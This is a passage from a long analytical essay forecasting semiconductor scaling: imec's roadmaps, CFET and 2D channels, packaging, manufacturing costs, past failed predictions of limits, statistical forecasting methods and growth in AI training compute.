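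That is 30% more than Apple's A17 Pro of 2023, but the two figures may not be comparable. If Huawei counts two layers over one footprint, each layer holds about 119 million transistors per square millimetre, fewer than Apple's M1 of 2020. The buyer pays for both layers, so the cost per transistor may not fall. To establish a scaling rule, Huawei would have to repeat the gain at regular intervals. If it relied on stacking alone, it would have to keep adding layers.

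### Channels a few atoms thick

When engineers shorten a transistor's gate, the gate loses control over the part of the channel farthest from it, and current leaks through. A thinner channel helps because all of it lies close to the gate. But silicon conducts poorly when it is only a few atoms thick, so researchers are testing materials that naturally form layers this thin, including tungsten disulphide. Clarke's *IMEC adds 2D semiconductor channels to logic scaling roadmap* describes how these layers could replace the silicon inside a gate-all-around transistor.

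In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC announced that they had made both n-type and p-type transistors from such materials, with gates 50 nm apart, on 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size in modern factories. James (2026) reports in *Post-silicon era gets closer* that the gates were 28 nm long and that 94% of the devices worked. Using full-size wafers and standard factory equipment is an important step because many laboratory transistors depend on methods that no factory could use.

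A yield of 94% is far too low for circuits. If failures are independent, all six transistors in an SRAM cell work only 69% of the time, and the chance that 1,000 transistors all work is about 1 in 10^27. A processor with 100 billion transistors needs a failure rate of about one in 100 billion, or spare circuits to replace the faulty ones. The spacing is also no tighter than N2's 48 nm, so these transistors don't yet increase density. imec doesn't expect products to use the materials until the A2 node, in about 2041.

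### imec's plans to 2041

imec works with most large chip makers and publishes a roadmap of the devices that it thinks they could build. The May 2026 edition gives physical dimensions for each process. Logic circuits consist of standard cells, small blocks whose width depends on the spacing between gates and whose height depends on the number and spacing of the wires that cross them. Multiplying gate spacing by cell height gives a measure of area:

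| Process | Expected year | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

A14's factor of 1.2 agrees well with TSMC's figure. Over the whole twelve years, logic density rises 3.2-fold, doubling about every seven years. The change in gate spacing alone would double density in about 40 years, so most of the gain comes from shorter cells. imec expects manufacturers to shorten cells by using finer wires, moving power lines to the back of the chip, and later stacking transistors.

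This pace depends on the target dates, which imec keeps postponing. In about 2022 it expected to reach A2 in 2036, as Bits&Chips reported, but it now expects to do so in about 2041, so the target slipped five years in about four. A3 slipped from 2035 to 2038 in little more than a year, according to Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva*. Logic density would still double in less than ten years if A3 slipped to 2042, but not if it slipped to 2044.

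Press reports give conflicting dates for CFET because they quote different editions of the roadmap. In January, *FinFETを超えるGAA構造の威力！ Samsung推進のMBCFETが実現する高性能チップの未来* (大原, 2026) described an edition with CFET arriving in about 2032. The May edition listed 2033, at A7, as the likely starting point. In November, imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that CFET would not enter commercial use until the 0.5 nm generation in 2036. The best date to use is 2036, because his statement is the most recent and he heads the institute.

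Wccftech describes another imec roadmap, with processes below 1 nm in 2034 and below 0.2 nm in 2046. These dates conflict with the May dates less than they seem to. A7 is the first process below 1 nm, and 2034 is only a year after its May date. A2, dated 2041, is the 0.2 nm process itself, so anything below 0.2 nm has to come later.

### How accurate earlier roadmaps were

The first dates in the older imec roadmap have already proved too early. It listed a new process about every two years, so counting back from A2 in 2036 gives N2 in 2024 and A14 in 2026. TSMC began producing N2 more than a year after its roadmap date and plans to produce A14 more than two years after its date. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* reported that nanosheets and a denser variant would last through A7, with CFET following. At the same two-year pace, CFET would arrive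 in 2032, which was about ten years away in 2022. As of late 2026, CFET is still about ten years away.

imec has an incentive to be optimistic, because companies pay to join its research programmes. Singer reports that its previous chief executive, Luc Van den hove, described its 20-year roadmap as even more aggressive than the industry's progress over the past decades.

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which chip makers and their suppliers wrote together until 2016, contained a much larger error. Its 2001 edition forecast clock speeds of almost 29 GHz by 2016, but the fastest mainstream processors that year ran at just over 4 GHz. The planners had assumed that transistors would keep getting faster without overheating, but Dennard scaling failed soon afterward. The last edition predicted much more accurately that gate lengths would stop shrinking around 2021, although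 tighter layouts kept increasing density.

Manufacturers' short-range plans have been more reliable than long-range roadmaps. In 2022 TSMC promised its N2 process for 2025 and just met the date, while its A16 process has slipped by about a year. A forecaster can reasonably allow a one-year error for a process that TSMC expects within three years. For an imec date ten years away, a delay of about five years would match the record so far.

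### What packaging can add

3D packaging, which joins finished dies side by side or on top of each other, is already in volume production. TSMC makes packages with 5.5 times the area of one lithography exposure, at yields above 98%, and plans to reach 14 times that area by 2028, or about 12,000 square millimetres including memory. Computing power per package rises quickly as a result, but most of the increase comes from buying more silicon.

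Packaging saves money when it lets a designer make each part of a chip on the cheapest suitable process. Since on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking, a designer can put it on an older process and reserve the newest for logic. imec plans to go further by building memory into the layer of silicon beneath the processor. It expects the density of this memory to rise from 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre by 2041, doubling about every five years.

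Shivam, in *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing*, explains that stacking chips by bonding whole wafers allows dense connections between layers but can pair a good die with a faulty one. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work, only 64% of two-layer stacks and 41% of four-layer stacks will work. If manufacturers stack separate dies instead, they can test them first and leave out the faulty ones, but the connections are much less dense than the wiring inside a die.

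Building each new layer directly on the last would give the densest connections, but ordinary silicon processing needs temperatures of up to 1,000°C, which would ruin the layers below. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign avoided this by transferring silicon sheets about 10 nm thick and processing them below 200°C. They stacked three layers of circuits with yields close to 100%. The demonstration was small, so the method has reached the second stage but not pilot production.

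### Who pays for the next process

A new process can reach volume production and still make computing more expensive. Suppose a wafer costs 50% more and holds 20% more transistors, so each transistor costs 25% more. If wafers make up half the price of a phone chip, a chip of the same size costs 25% more. If it also does 20% more work, each operation costs 4% more. If wafers make up only a tenth of the price of an AI processor, the same change raises its price by 5% and cuts the cost per operation by 12.5%. Makers of AI processors can therefore afford processes that phone makers can't, which helps explain why TSMC now develops separate processes for the two markets.

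Factories have also become more expensive. Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. A leading factory cost about $14 billion in 2015, so the rule implies more than $90 billion by 2026. The actual cost has risen more slowly, doubling in about ten years. TSMC plans to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, which is less than $28 billion per factory.

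The chip market is growing faster than factory costs. Silicon Semiconductor reports TSMC's forecast that annual chip sales will pass $1 trillion in 2026 and reach about $1.5 trillion by 2030, a rate that would double sales about every seven years. If both trends continue, the cost of a new factory will be a shrinking share of industry revenue. But that cost includes only the building and its machines, not the research needed to design the process.

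In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated how much research it takes to sustain Moore's law. They approximated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. They then defined research productivity as the growth rate of transistor counts divided by the number of researchers. Transistor counts had grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but the number of researchers had risen 18-fold. Productivity had therefore fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving roughly every ten years.

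In this model, research effort has to double every decade to keep the growth rate constant. If effort stopped rising, the doubling time for whole-chip density would increase from 4.4 years to almost nine after a decade. Growth has also slowed since Bloom and colleagues collected their data, which suggests that research productivity has fallen further. Their measure is flawed because it counts all research spending against one kind of output. Chip companies also pay for research on energy use, reliability and packaging, and rival companies duplicate some of each other's work.

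Thompson and Spanuth (2021) made a related argument about demand in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. For decades, large sales of general-purpose processors paid for better ones, which attracted more buyers. When progress slows, a specialised chip stays ahead for longer, so customers need fewer copies to recover its design cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimated that a specialised chip 100 times as fast as an ordinary processor needed sales of about 83,000 units when ordinary processors improved by 48% a year, but only about 15,000 when they improved by 8%. As profitable applications switch to their own chips, fewer customers are left to fund improvements in general-purpose ones.

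About 25 companies made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s. Only Intel, Samsung and TSMC still develop leading-edge processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (2026). With so few companies left, a technical mistake at one can delay a large part of the industry.

Demand for AI chips has so far prevented the funding shortage that Thompson and Spanuth feared, at least for those chips. AI processors are specialised, but their market is large enough to pay for new processes. TSMC expects AI and other high-performance computing to make up about 55% of chip demand, compared with 20% for smartphones. It plans to build nine new factory phases in 2026, more than twice its usual number, and some customers are already paying for future capacity. Rajendiran (2026) reports in *The Shift to System-Level AI Drives Next-Generation Silicon*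 that developers will soon add 30 to 40 gigawatts of data centres a year, up from 5 or 6.

Strong demand doesn't necessarily lead to better transistors. TSMC plans to expand its N2 and A16 capacity by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, almost tripling it, while transistor density rises by only about a fifth. Much of the new money will therefore buy more factories for current technology. The money also makes research more dependent on one group of customers. If spending on AI fell in the early 2030s, manufacturers would lose revenue just when they had to pay for CFET.

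### Whether AI could do the research

AI systems could counter the fall in research productivity by doing some of the research. In the model of Bloom and colleagues, a tenfold increase in research effort would offset about 34 years of decline at the historical rate. The number of human researchers could never grow tenfold quickly, but the number of copies of an AI system could, if the system were good enough and there were enough chips to run it. Better chips would then let AI systems do more research, which would improve chips again.

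The model includes only total effort, though, and chip research also needs physical experiments. Engineers change a process, make test wafers and measure the results, and an advanced wafer can spend about three months in the factory. Suppose each round takes another month of analysis and planning. An AI system that did that month's work instantly would cut the round from four months to three and speed up progress by only a third. It could speed up progress further by running many experiments at once, which needs more machines and wafers, or by predicting which ones will fail, which needs simulations accurate enough to replace some of the tests.

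Chip design is easier to speed up because most of the work is already done on computers. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours. Other researchers disputed whether its layouts were better than those of existing commercial software. Even if they were, they would mostly increase the work done per transistor and would not solve the manufacturing problems of CFET or atom-thin channels.

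imec quotes Vandenameele as agreeing that removing one bottleneck may simply shift the limit elsewhere, so he wants specialists in different parts of the chip to work through designs together. AI could speed up that coordination, but the factory would still have to test each new combination. If AI speeds up manufacturing research, the time between working circuits and volume production should shrink. Volume production of CFET before 2030 would mean a shorter gap than any of the three earlier technologies had.

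## Putting a date and a probability on the end

Since the early 1970s, engineers have repeatedly predicted that chip progress would end within about ten years. Most of those dates passed and progress continued, but a few of the limits they cited did take effect. Comparing the failed predictions with the successful ones helps a forecaster judge the limits that engineers cite today.

### Predicted limits and what happened

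| Forecast | Predicted limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor size, 1972 | Channels no shorter than about 150 nm | Gates were about 20 nm long by 2019 |
| Optical lithography, 1977 | Lines no narrower than 1,440 nm | Ultraviolet light now prints lines of 40 nm |
| Optical lithography, 1994 | Replacement by about 1998, at 200 nm | EUV entered volume production in 2019 |
| Voltage, 1974 | Leakage prevents further cuts (no date) | Took effect by about 2005 |
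| Moore, 1975 | Doubling slows to every two years by 1980 | Slowed at once, to that rate |
| Industry roadmap, last edition | Gates stop shrinking around 2021 | Roughly right, but density kept rising |
| Industry roadmap, 2022 | Main dimensions stop shrinking around 2028 | Not yet known |

The 1972 limit comes from *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, by Hoeneisen and Mead of the California Institute of Technology. A shorter channel needs more atoms added to the silicon, or current will flow between the contacts even when the transistor is off. Switching the transistor on then requires a stronger electric field across the gate's insulator. The insulator breaks down if the field is too strong, and electrons tunnel through it if it is thinner than about 5 nm. These conditions gave a minimum channel length of 150 nm at 0.7 volts, or 240 nm at 2 volts.

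Hoeneisen and Mead's minimum channel length was about a tenth of the shortest then in use. They calculated that the industry would reach this limit within a decade, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling every year. Mead recalled in an interview, *Q&A*, that the limit was about two orders of magnitude smaller than anybody had thought. Although optimistic for its time, the estimate proved too pessimistic. CMOS dimensions were below 100 nm by 2006, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*. Hoeneisen and Mead also put the maximum density at 100 million transistors per square centimetre, but Intel's Haswell had eight times that in 2013.

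Hoeneisen and Mead had specified that their limit covered only flat silicon transistors with silicon dioxide insulators. Manufacturers first accepted thinner insulators that leaked more, then switched to a different insulator in 2007 and to upright fins in 2011. In a less prominent result, Hoeneisen and Mead found that heat would limit how fast transistors in complementary circuits could switch rather than how small they could be. That result lasted better, and processors reached the heat limit about thirty years later.

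Optical lithography has the longest list of missed end dates. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced them to the values that experts put into the formula for the narrowest printable line, k × λ / NA. In 1977 experts took k to be 1.0, the shortest usable wavelength (λ) to be about 240 nm and the largest usable numerical aperture (NA) of the lens to be 0.167. They expected X-rays or electron beams to replace optical lithography before the end of the decade.

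The apparent physical limit on aperture depended on what chip makers were used to. A lens with a larger numerical aperture (NA) keeps a shallower depth in focus, about 0.5 × λ / NA². Chip makers wanted that depth to be at least three times the line width, which at k = 1.0 requires an NA of no more than 0.5 / 3, or 0.167. They later learned to work with a depth about equal to the line width, which allowed an NA of 0.50. Nikon and Canon built lenses of a size that experts had ruled out, while better light-sensitive films and tighter process control reduced k.

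| Assumptions | Wavelength (nm) | NA | k | Narrowest line (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in 1977 | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| Shallower focus, larger lenses | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 |
| Better films and control as well | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Best ultraviolet machines today | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 |

The limit fell 36-fold between the first row and the last. Larger apertures contributed a factor of 8.1 and lower values of k a factor of 3.6. Shorter wavelengths, which the experts had thought were the only practical way forward, contributed a factor of only 1.24.

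When Henderson wrote, experts had moved the limit of optical lithography to 200 nm and expected a successor within three or four years. A later roadmap called for a successor at 100 nm, but Griff Resor wrote that the roadmap "didn't last long". IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which SemiWiki says was based on the false assumption that light could not print below 250 nm. SemiWiki adds that light has since reached 14 nm, but 14 nm is a node name rather than a line width.

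Better resolution was not enough for a successor to take over. Fabian Pease notes that researchers had used electron beams to make 10 nm features by about 1963, and argues that a new technology has to be ten times better than the established one it replaces.

Extending the trend gave a better forecast than these limits did. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) reported that the smallest feature on commercial chips had been shrinking by about 13% a year, a rate that would take it to 100 nm around 2000. The industry reached 100 nm a few years later than that.

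Moore's forecasts also started from trends, and he wrote in 1995 that he "did not expect much precision" from his original estimate. His 1975 forecast added a limit, the exhaustion of wasted space on the chip, and that limit did slow growth. The industry roadmap has been less consistent. By the 2022 edition, its date for the end of shrinking had moved from about 2021 to about 2028, getting later about as fast as time passed.

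The end of Dennard scaling is the clearest case of a limit that took effect. Engineers had known about the heat problem for decades. A National Academies report, written when features were about 2 micrometres wide, warned that shrinking transistors at a constant voltage raises power density with the cube of the scaling factor, so a typical step of 1.4 produces 2.7 times the heat per square millimetre. Dennard's group had identified leakage as the cause in 1974. But nobody derived a reliable date from these warnings, and the industry's 2001 roadmap still projected rising clock speeds.

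The limits that failed depended on things people could improve, such as a lens, an insulator or a factory's control of focus. The leakage limit depends on temperature, and better engineering of the same kind of switch can't remove it at room temperature. Moore's limit on wasted space was also firm, because a chip can't use more than all of its area. A forecaster should therefore list every value that goes into a predicted limit and identify which are constants of nature and which only describe current practice.

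This record probably makes forecasts of limits look less accurate than they are. Henderson studied optical lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long. Charge-coupled memories and 157 nm lithography failed early, and few people write histories of forecasts that such technologies would fail.

Difficulties a few years ahead are also weak evidence of an end to progress. Roadmaps used to mark problems with no known solution in red, and engineers called a solid block of them the "red brick wall". SpaceNews quotes the engineer James Meindl as saying that the wall looked serious even five years ahead, but that it generally had in the past too.

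### Forecasting with a random walk

A trend forecast is more useful with a measure of its likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed one by treating the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock. A lucky year lowers the cost permanently, because the next year's change starts from the new level. In an ordinary trend line, the cost returns to the line after each shock. The forecast for h years ahead is today's y plus h times the estimated drift.

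The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, adding a variance of s² each year, where s is the yearly volatility (the standard deviation of the shocks). The estimated drift is also uncertain. If it comes from m past yearly changes, its variance is s²/m, and projecting it h years ahead multiplies that by h². The total variance is:

s²(h + h²/m)

With five years of data, future shocks and uncertainty about the trend matter equally at a horizon of five years. Beyond that, uncertainty about the trend matters more.

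Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with the known costs. They began with 66 technologies, including transistors and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead, basing each on five yearly changes in cost.

The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute this mainly to shocks in neighbouring years, which tend to go in the same direction. Adding one correlation parameter, shared by all the technologies, made the formula fit the data. Longer histories improved the forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes that they mainly tested. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although the difference was not statistically significant up to 11 years.

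The data on transistor costs cover 38 years, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Extending that trend for ten years gives a 148-fold fall in cost. The variance is 0.24² × (10 + 100/37), or 0.73, and doubling it to match the back-test gives a standard deviation of 1.21. The 95% range is then a fall of between 14-fold and about 1,600-fold. The chance of the cost falling by less than half is below one in a thousand.

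The steady fall in transistor costs has since ended, and by Hutcheson's example the real cost now takes about 20 years to halve. The method gave almost no warning of this because it assumes that the average rate of improvement stays the same forever, and its error bars describe variation around that trend. A limit that has not yet slowed progress doesn't affect the estimated drift or volatility, so the calculation can't include it.

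The choice of technologies also favours continued progress. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at each complete series, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. They dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year.

### Forecasting from cumulative production

Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, links cost to experience rather than time. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost per unit falls by the same percentage. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) proposed restating Moore's law in this form.

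Suppose the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production has been doubling every two years. Over the next ten years:

| Cumulative production | Doublings | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every two years | 5 | 67% |
| Doubles every year | 10 | 89% |
| Annual output stops growing | 2.0 | 36% |

A forecast based only on time gives 67% in all three cases. The last row shows how progress can slow without any physical limit, because when annual output is constant, each doubling of the cumulative total takes longer than the one before.

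Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared forecasts from experience curves and Moore's law for 51 products and technologies. The two performed about equally well because cumulative production usually grows by a constant percentage each year. If each such increase lowers the cost by a constant percentage, the cost also falls by a constant percentage each year, as Moore's law predicts. Past data can distinguish the two only if production has been erratic.

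The test favored Wright's law because Lafond and colleagues assumed the forecaster knew future production. In practice, the forecaster has to predict production too. Cause and effect can also run the other way, with lower prices raising production because customers buy more.

For chips, the two approaches now give different forecasts. AI demand has pushed production above its old trend, so Wright's law predicts faster improvement. TSMC's plans don't include faster improvement in transistor density, which is due to rise far more slowly than the company's capacity. More production may still lower the price of a finished wafer, but that needs a separate forecast.

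### A forecast for GPUs from 2022

Neither a random walk nor Wright's law includes a ceiling. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu added one in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). In data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, they found that the number of cores and the size in the name of the manufacturing process accounted for nearly all the differences in speed.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended both trends until each reached a limit. The limits they sampled for process size were never below 0.7 nm, and most were below 3 nm. Once process size reached its limit, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors in each. The smallest number in the data was about 600,000 transistors per core, and they assumed a minimum near or somewhat above that. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates.

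In the model's median forecast, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and GPUs stop getting faster in 2033, with a range of 2027 to 2035 for the final limit. Maximum speed is between 100 and 1,000 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, not counting Tensor Cores. Fitting the model to typical GPUs instead of the fastest ones moves the two medians to 2034 and 2039, although the physical limits are the same.

Chips released since then are consistent with the forecast so far. These are the 32-bit speeds that Nvidia publishes for its fastest gaming GPUs:

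| GPU | Year | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 36 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 83 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 105 |

Speed doubled every 2.8 years over the whole period, close to the 2.7 years in the model. At the model's rate, a successor to the RTX 5090 would reach 1,000 trillion in about 2033 or 2034. But between the two newer chips, speed grew much more slowly, at a rate that would double it in six or seven years, because Nvidia made both on closely related processes. The forecast excluded three-dimensional designs such as AMD's MI300X, which reached 163 trillion in 2023 by combining eight processor dies in a stacked package.

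The GPUs have therefore entered the predicted range of maximum speeds, but this doesn't confirm that a limit exists, because an exponential without a ceiling would have passed through the same range at about the same time. Only a stall before or around 2035 would support the model over a simple exponential trend.

The forecast's weakest assumption is that a process name gives a transistor's size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu recognised the problem but kept the names because they had tracked real dimensions well in the past. The names are still on schedule, since A14 stands for 1.4 nm and is due in 2028. But imec's roadmap puts A14's gates 45 nm apart, so a limit based on the size of a silicon atom doesn't apply to the name, and if the forecast is right, it will be for other reasons.

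The predicted maximum is also a poor guide to AI training performance. In 2022, Nvidia's H100 already exceeded the top of the range, performing about 1,000 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second with its Tensor Cores.

*Predicting GPU performance* contains an error in its estimate of performance per dollar. It gives 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar over three years of use, but that is the total one GPU would perform in three years at the predicted speeds. At a price of $2,000 per GPU, the correct figure is about 5 × 10^18 to 5 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar. On the forum LessWrong, its authors explained that they had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found future prices too hard to estimate.

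### Laplace's rule and the waves that did not continue

A forecaster can also ask how often past technologies had a successor. The six S-curves that Burg and Ausubel fitted to Intel's chip density give six successes in six attempts. That doesn't make the chance of another success 100%, because even an unreliable process can produce six successes in a row.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If every possible success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, then after S successes in N attempts the chance of another success is:

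(S + 1) / (N + 2)

For six out of six, this is 7/8, or 88%. If the seventh succeeds, the chance of an eighth is 8/9, so the chance of both is 7/8 × 8/9 = 7/9, or 78%. In general, the chance of at least j more successes is 7 / (7 + j).

This formula gives an even chance of seven more waves. Each past wave raised density about 14-fold, so seven would raise it about 100-million-fold. Estimates of the minimum transistor size leave room for a 10- to 370-fold increase, which is less than one wave at the lower end and just over two at the upper end. Laplace's rule ignores these physical limits because it uses only the number of successes. It also treats the six waves as established, although the evidence for them is weak.

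Another problem is selection. People write about chip density because it kept growing. If it had stalled in 1990, forecasters would be counting the successes of some other trend. A fairer estimate would also include other trends that once looked just as reliable, whether or not they lasted.

In 2000, ten quantities in computing were growing exponentially, or close to it: clock speed, single-thread speed, transistors per die, transistors per package, whole-chip density, logic density, on-chip memory density, transistors per dollar, computations per joule and magnetic storage density. By 2025, clock speed and on-chip memory density had stopped improving, and transistors per dollar no longer grew steadily. MIT Technology Review describes growth in magnetic storage density as very slow, so it is reasonable to count that as a fourth failed trend. There is no sign of this slowdown in Farmer and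 Lafond's data, in which the cost of hard disks fell by 44% a year over 20 years.

Six of the ten trends therefore survived for 25 years. By Laplace's rule, the probability that another trend will survive as long is 7/12, or 58%. The waves in chip density came 8.4 years apart on average. If the risk of the trend ending is constant, a 58% chance of surviving 25 years implies an 83% chance of surviving one average gap between waves (8.4 years) and a 70% chance of surviving two (16.8 years).

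| Evidence | One more wave | Two more waves |
|---|---|---|
| Six waves in chip density | 88% | 78% |
| Ten quantities since 2000 | 83% | 70% |
| Density, clock speed and magnetic storage only | 73% | 54% |

The last row overcorrects, since clock speed and magnetic storage are on the list because they stalled. The ten quantities are a better sample, but they overlap, and one cause can stop several of them at once, so they provide less evidence than ten independent trends would.

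### A combined forecast for transistor density

To combine this evidence, a forecaster has to choose one quantity and one test. This example uses the transistor density of a whole processor chip made on the densest process in volume production. Under the ten-year test, progress has ended if density rises by less than a factor of 1.41 in five years.

Past trends give a starting estimate of how likely a trend is to end. If 58% of trends last at least 25 years and the risk of ending is constant, about 10% of the remaining trends end in each five-year period.

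Manufacturers' plans give a much higher figure for the near future. TSMC says N2 is 1.15 times as dense as N3E, and A14 is 1.2 times as dense as N2. Density would therefore rise 1.38-fold between late 2023 and late 2028, just below the threshold. If this estimate has a standard error of 10%, the chance of falling below the threshold is about 60%. Allowing for a one-in-four chance that A14 comes a year late raises it to 65%.

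imec's roadmap implies that whole-chip density will rise about 1.5-fold from 2028 to 2033 if its dates hold, or about 1.3-fold if they slip as much as its earlier dates did. The threshold lies between these figures, so the plans suggest about a 50% chance of reaching it. The outlook for the following five years is similar, with CFET expected in 2036.

After that, physical limits matter more. Imec's roadmap would raise density about threefold by 2038. If physical limits allow a tenfold gain in total, about another threefold remains, or 1.6 doublings. That is enough to keep density above the threshold until about 2054 at the latest, but each step is likely to be harder than the one before. The 50% probability for those years is a judgement.

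The table averages the two estimates. TSMC's plans get three-quarters of the weight because the company usually comes within a year of its short-term dates. The longer-term estimates get half. The result is illustrative, and readers can recalculate it with their own inputs.

| Period | From past trends | From plans and physics | Chance of ending, if it has not already | Chance of ending by then |
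|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2028 | 10% | 65% | 51% | 51% |
| 2028–2033 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 66% |
| 2033–2038 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 76% |
| 2038–2043 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 83% |
| 2043–2048 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 88% |

That leaves a 12% chance that density passes the test in every period up to 2048. The true chance is a little lower, because a slow five-year stretch could also start partway through one of these periods.

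The random walk provides a rough check on the first row. Apple's chips doubled in density every 4.4 years between 2018 and 2023, a drift of 0.16 a year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, and their fitted line gives a volatility of 0.14 for that drift. With five years of data and twice the plain variance, the chance that density rises less than 1.41-fold in the next five years is about 24%. This is higher than the 10% from past trends because five years of data leave the drift very uncertain. It is well below 65% because the calculation doesn't include TSMC's plans.

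An even chance of an "end" by 2028 sounds dramatic, but it mostly reflects how close TSMC's plan is to the threshold. At the planned rate, density would still rise 1.9-fold per decade. CFET could also speed up growth again after density had failed the test. A different definition changes the answer far more than any reasonable change to the inputs:

| Definition of the end | Result for whole-chip density |
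|---|---|
| Doubling takes more than two years | Already met |
| More than five years, for five years | Nearly certain by 2028 |
| More than ten years, for five years | 51% by 2028, 66% by 2033 |
| More than ten years, for ten years | About 40% by 2033 |
| More than twenty years, for five years | About 8% by 2028 |

Manufacturers would have to beat TSMC's plan by 45% to avoid meeting the five-year version. The version that requires ten slow years can't be met before 2033, but forecasters who use it are less likely to mistake a late technology for a permanent limit.

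The choice of quantity matters just as much. On-chip memory density has already met the ten-year test. For logic density, A14's gain is 23% instead of 20%. If N2's logic gain was also 15%, the five-year rise is 1.41-fold, almost exactly at the threshold. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's AI chips doubled every 1.6 years between the A100 and Rubin, so it is far from meeting the test.

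## Forecasting training compute under each outcome

Transistor density could fail the ten-year test by 2028 while the compute that goes into AI models keeps growing quickly. A forecast of training compute has to keep the sources of that growth apart:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

Chips never reach their peak speed in practice, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) gives enough detail to calculate it for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, those chips could have performed about 10^26 FLOP in that time. The run took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so utilisation was about 40%.

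In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured the growth of the first two factors across 57 machines. Each ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when it began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips per machine grew 1.6-fold a year. Speed per chip also grew 1.6-fold a year, compared with 1.38-fold for AI chips in general, probably because the owners of leading machines buy the newest chips. The total speed of leading machines therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year.

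Training runs also became 1.4 times as long each year, which brings the growth to 3.5-fold, but the training compute of the largest models grew 4.2-fold. Part of the gap arises because company machines sped up 2.7-fold a year at 16 bits, while those of governments and universities sped up only 1.9-fold. The rest comes from smaller number formats. Company machines sped up 3.0-fold a year if each is rated at its fastest format, and multiplying that by the 1.4-fold growth in run length gives 4.2.

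Utilisation has contributed little to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, in which it rose about 1.1-fold a year, though the data are also consistent with no rise. Increasing utilisation from 40% to the maximum of 100% would multiply training compute by 2.5.

### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates that look contradictory at first. Most of the rates below come from its *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026.

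| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | Recent trend |
| Total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Performance per dollar of those chips | 1.49-fold | Since 2023 |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4-fold | Since 2020 |

The growth in training cost and the growth in chip performance per dollar multiply to 5.2-fold, close to the growth in training compute. Most of the growth in compute has therefore come from higher spending.

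Training compute has grown twice as fast as chip sales because the training figure tracks a few very large runs, while the sales figure covers the whole world. Longer runs explain a factor of 1.4 of the difference. The remaining factor of about 1.4 could roughly be explained by the largest runs using a growing share of the world's chips each year, and partly by smaller number formats. The comparison is loose because the rates cover different years. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of closed models are scarce after early 2025.

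Neither source of extra growth can last. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* models a developer who has a fixed deadline and chooses when to start training. Starting later leaves less time for the run but allows better chips, better algorithms and a larger budget. If these improvements together multiply the useful work done per day by exp(g) each year, and the developer can't upgrade during the run, then a run from time s to time T does work proportional to exp(gs) × (T − s). This is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years. With g = 1.33, or 3.8-fold growth a year, the best length is nine months. Epoch AI uses a limit of about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

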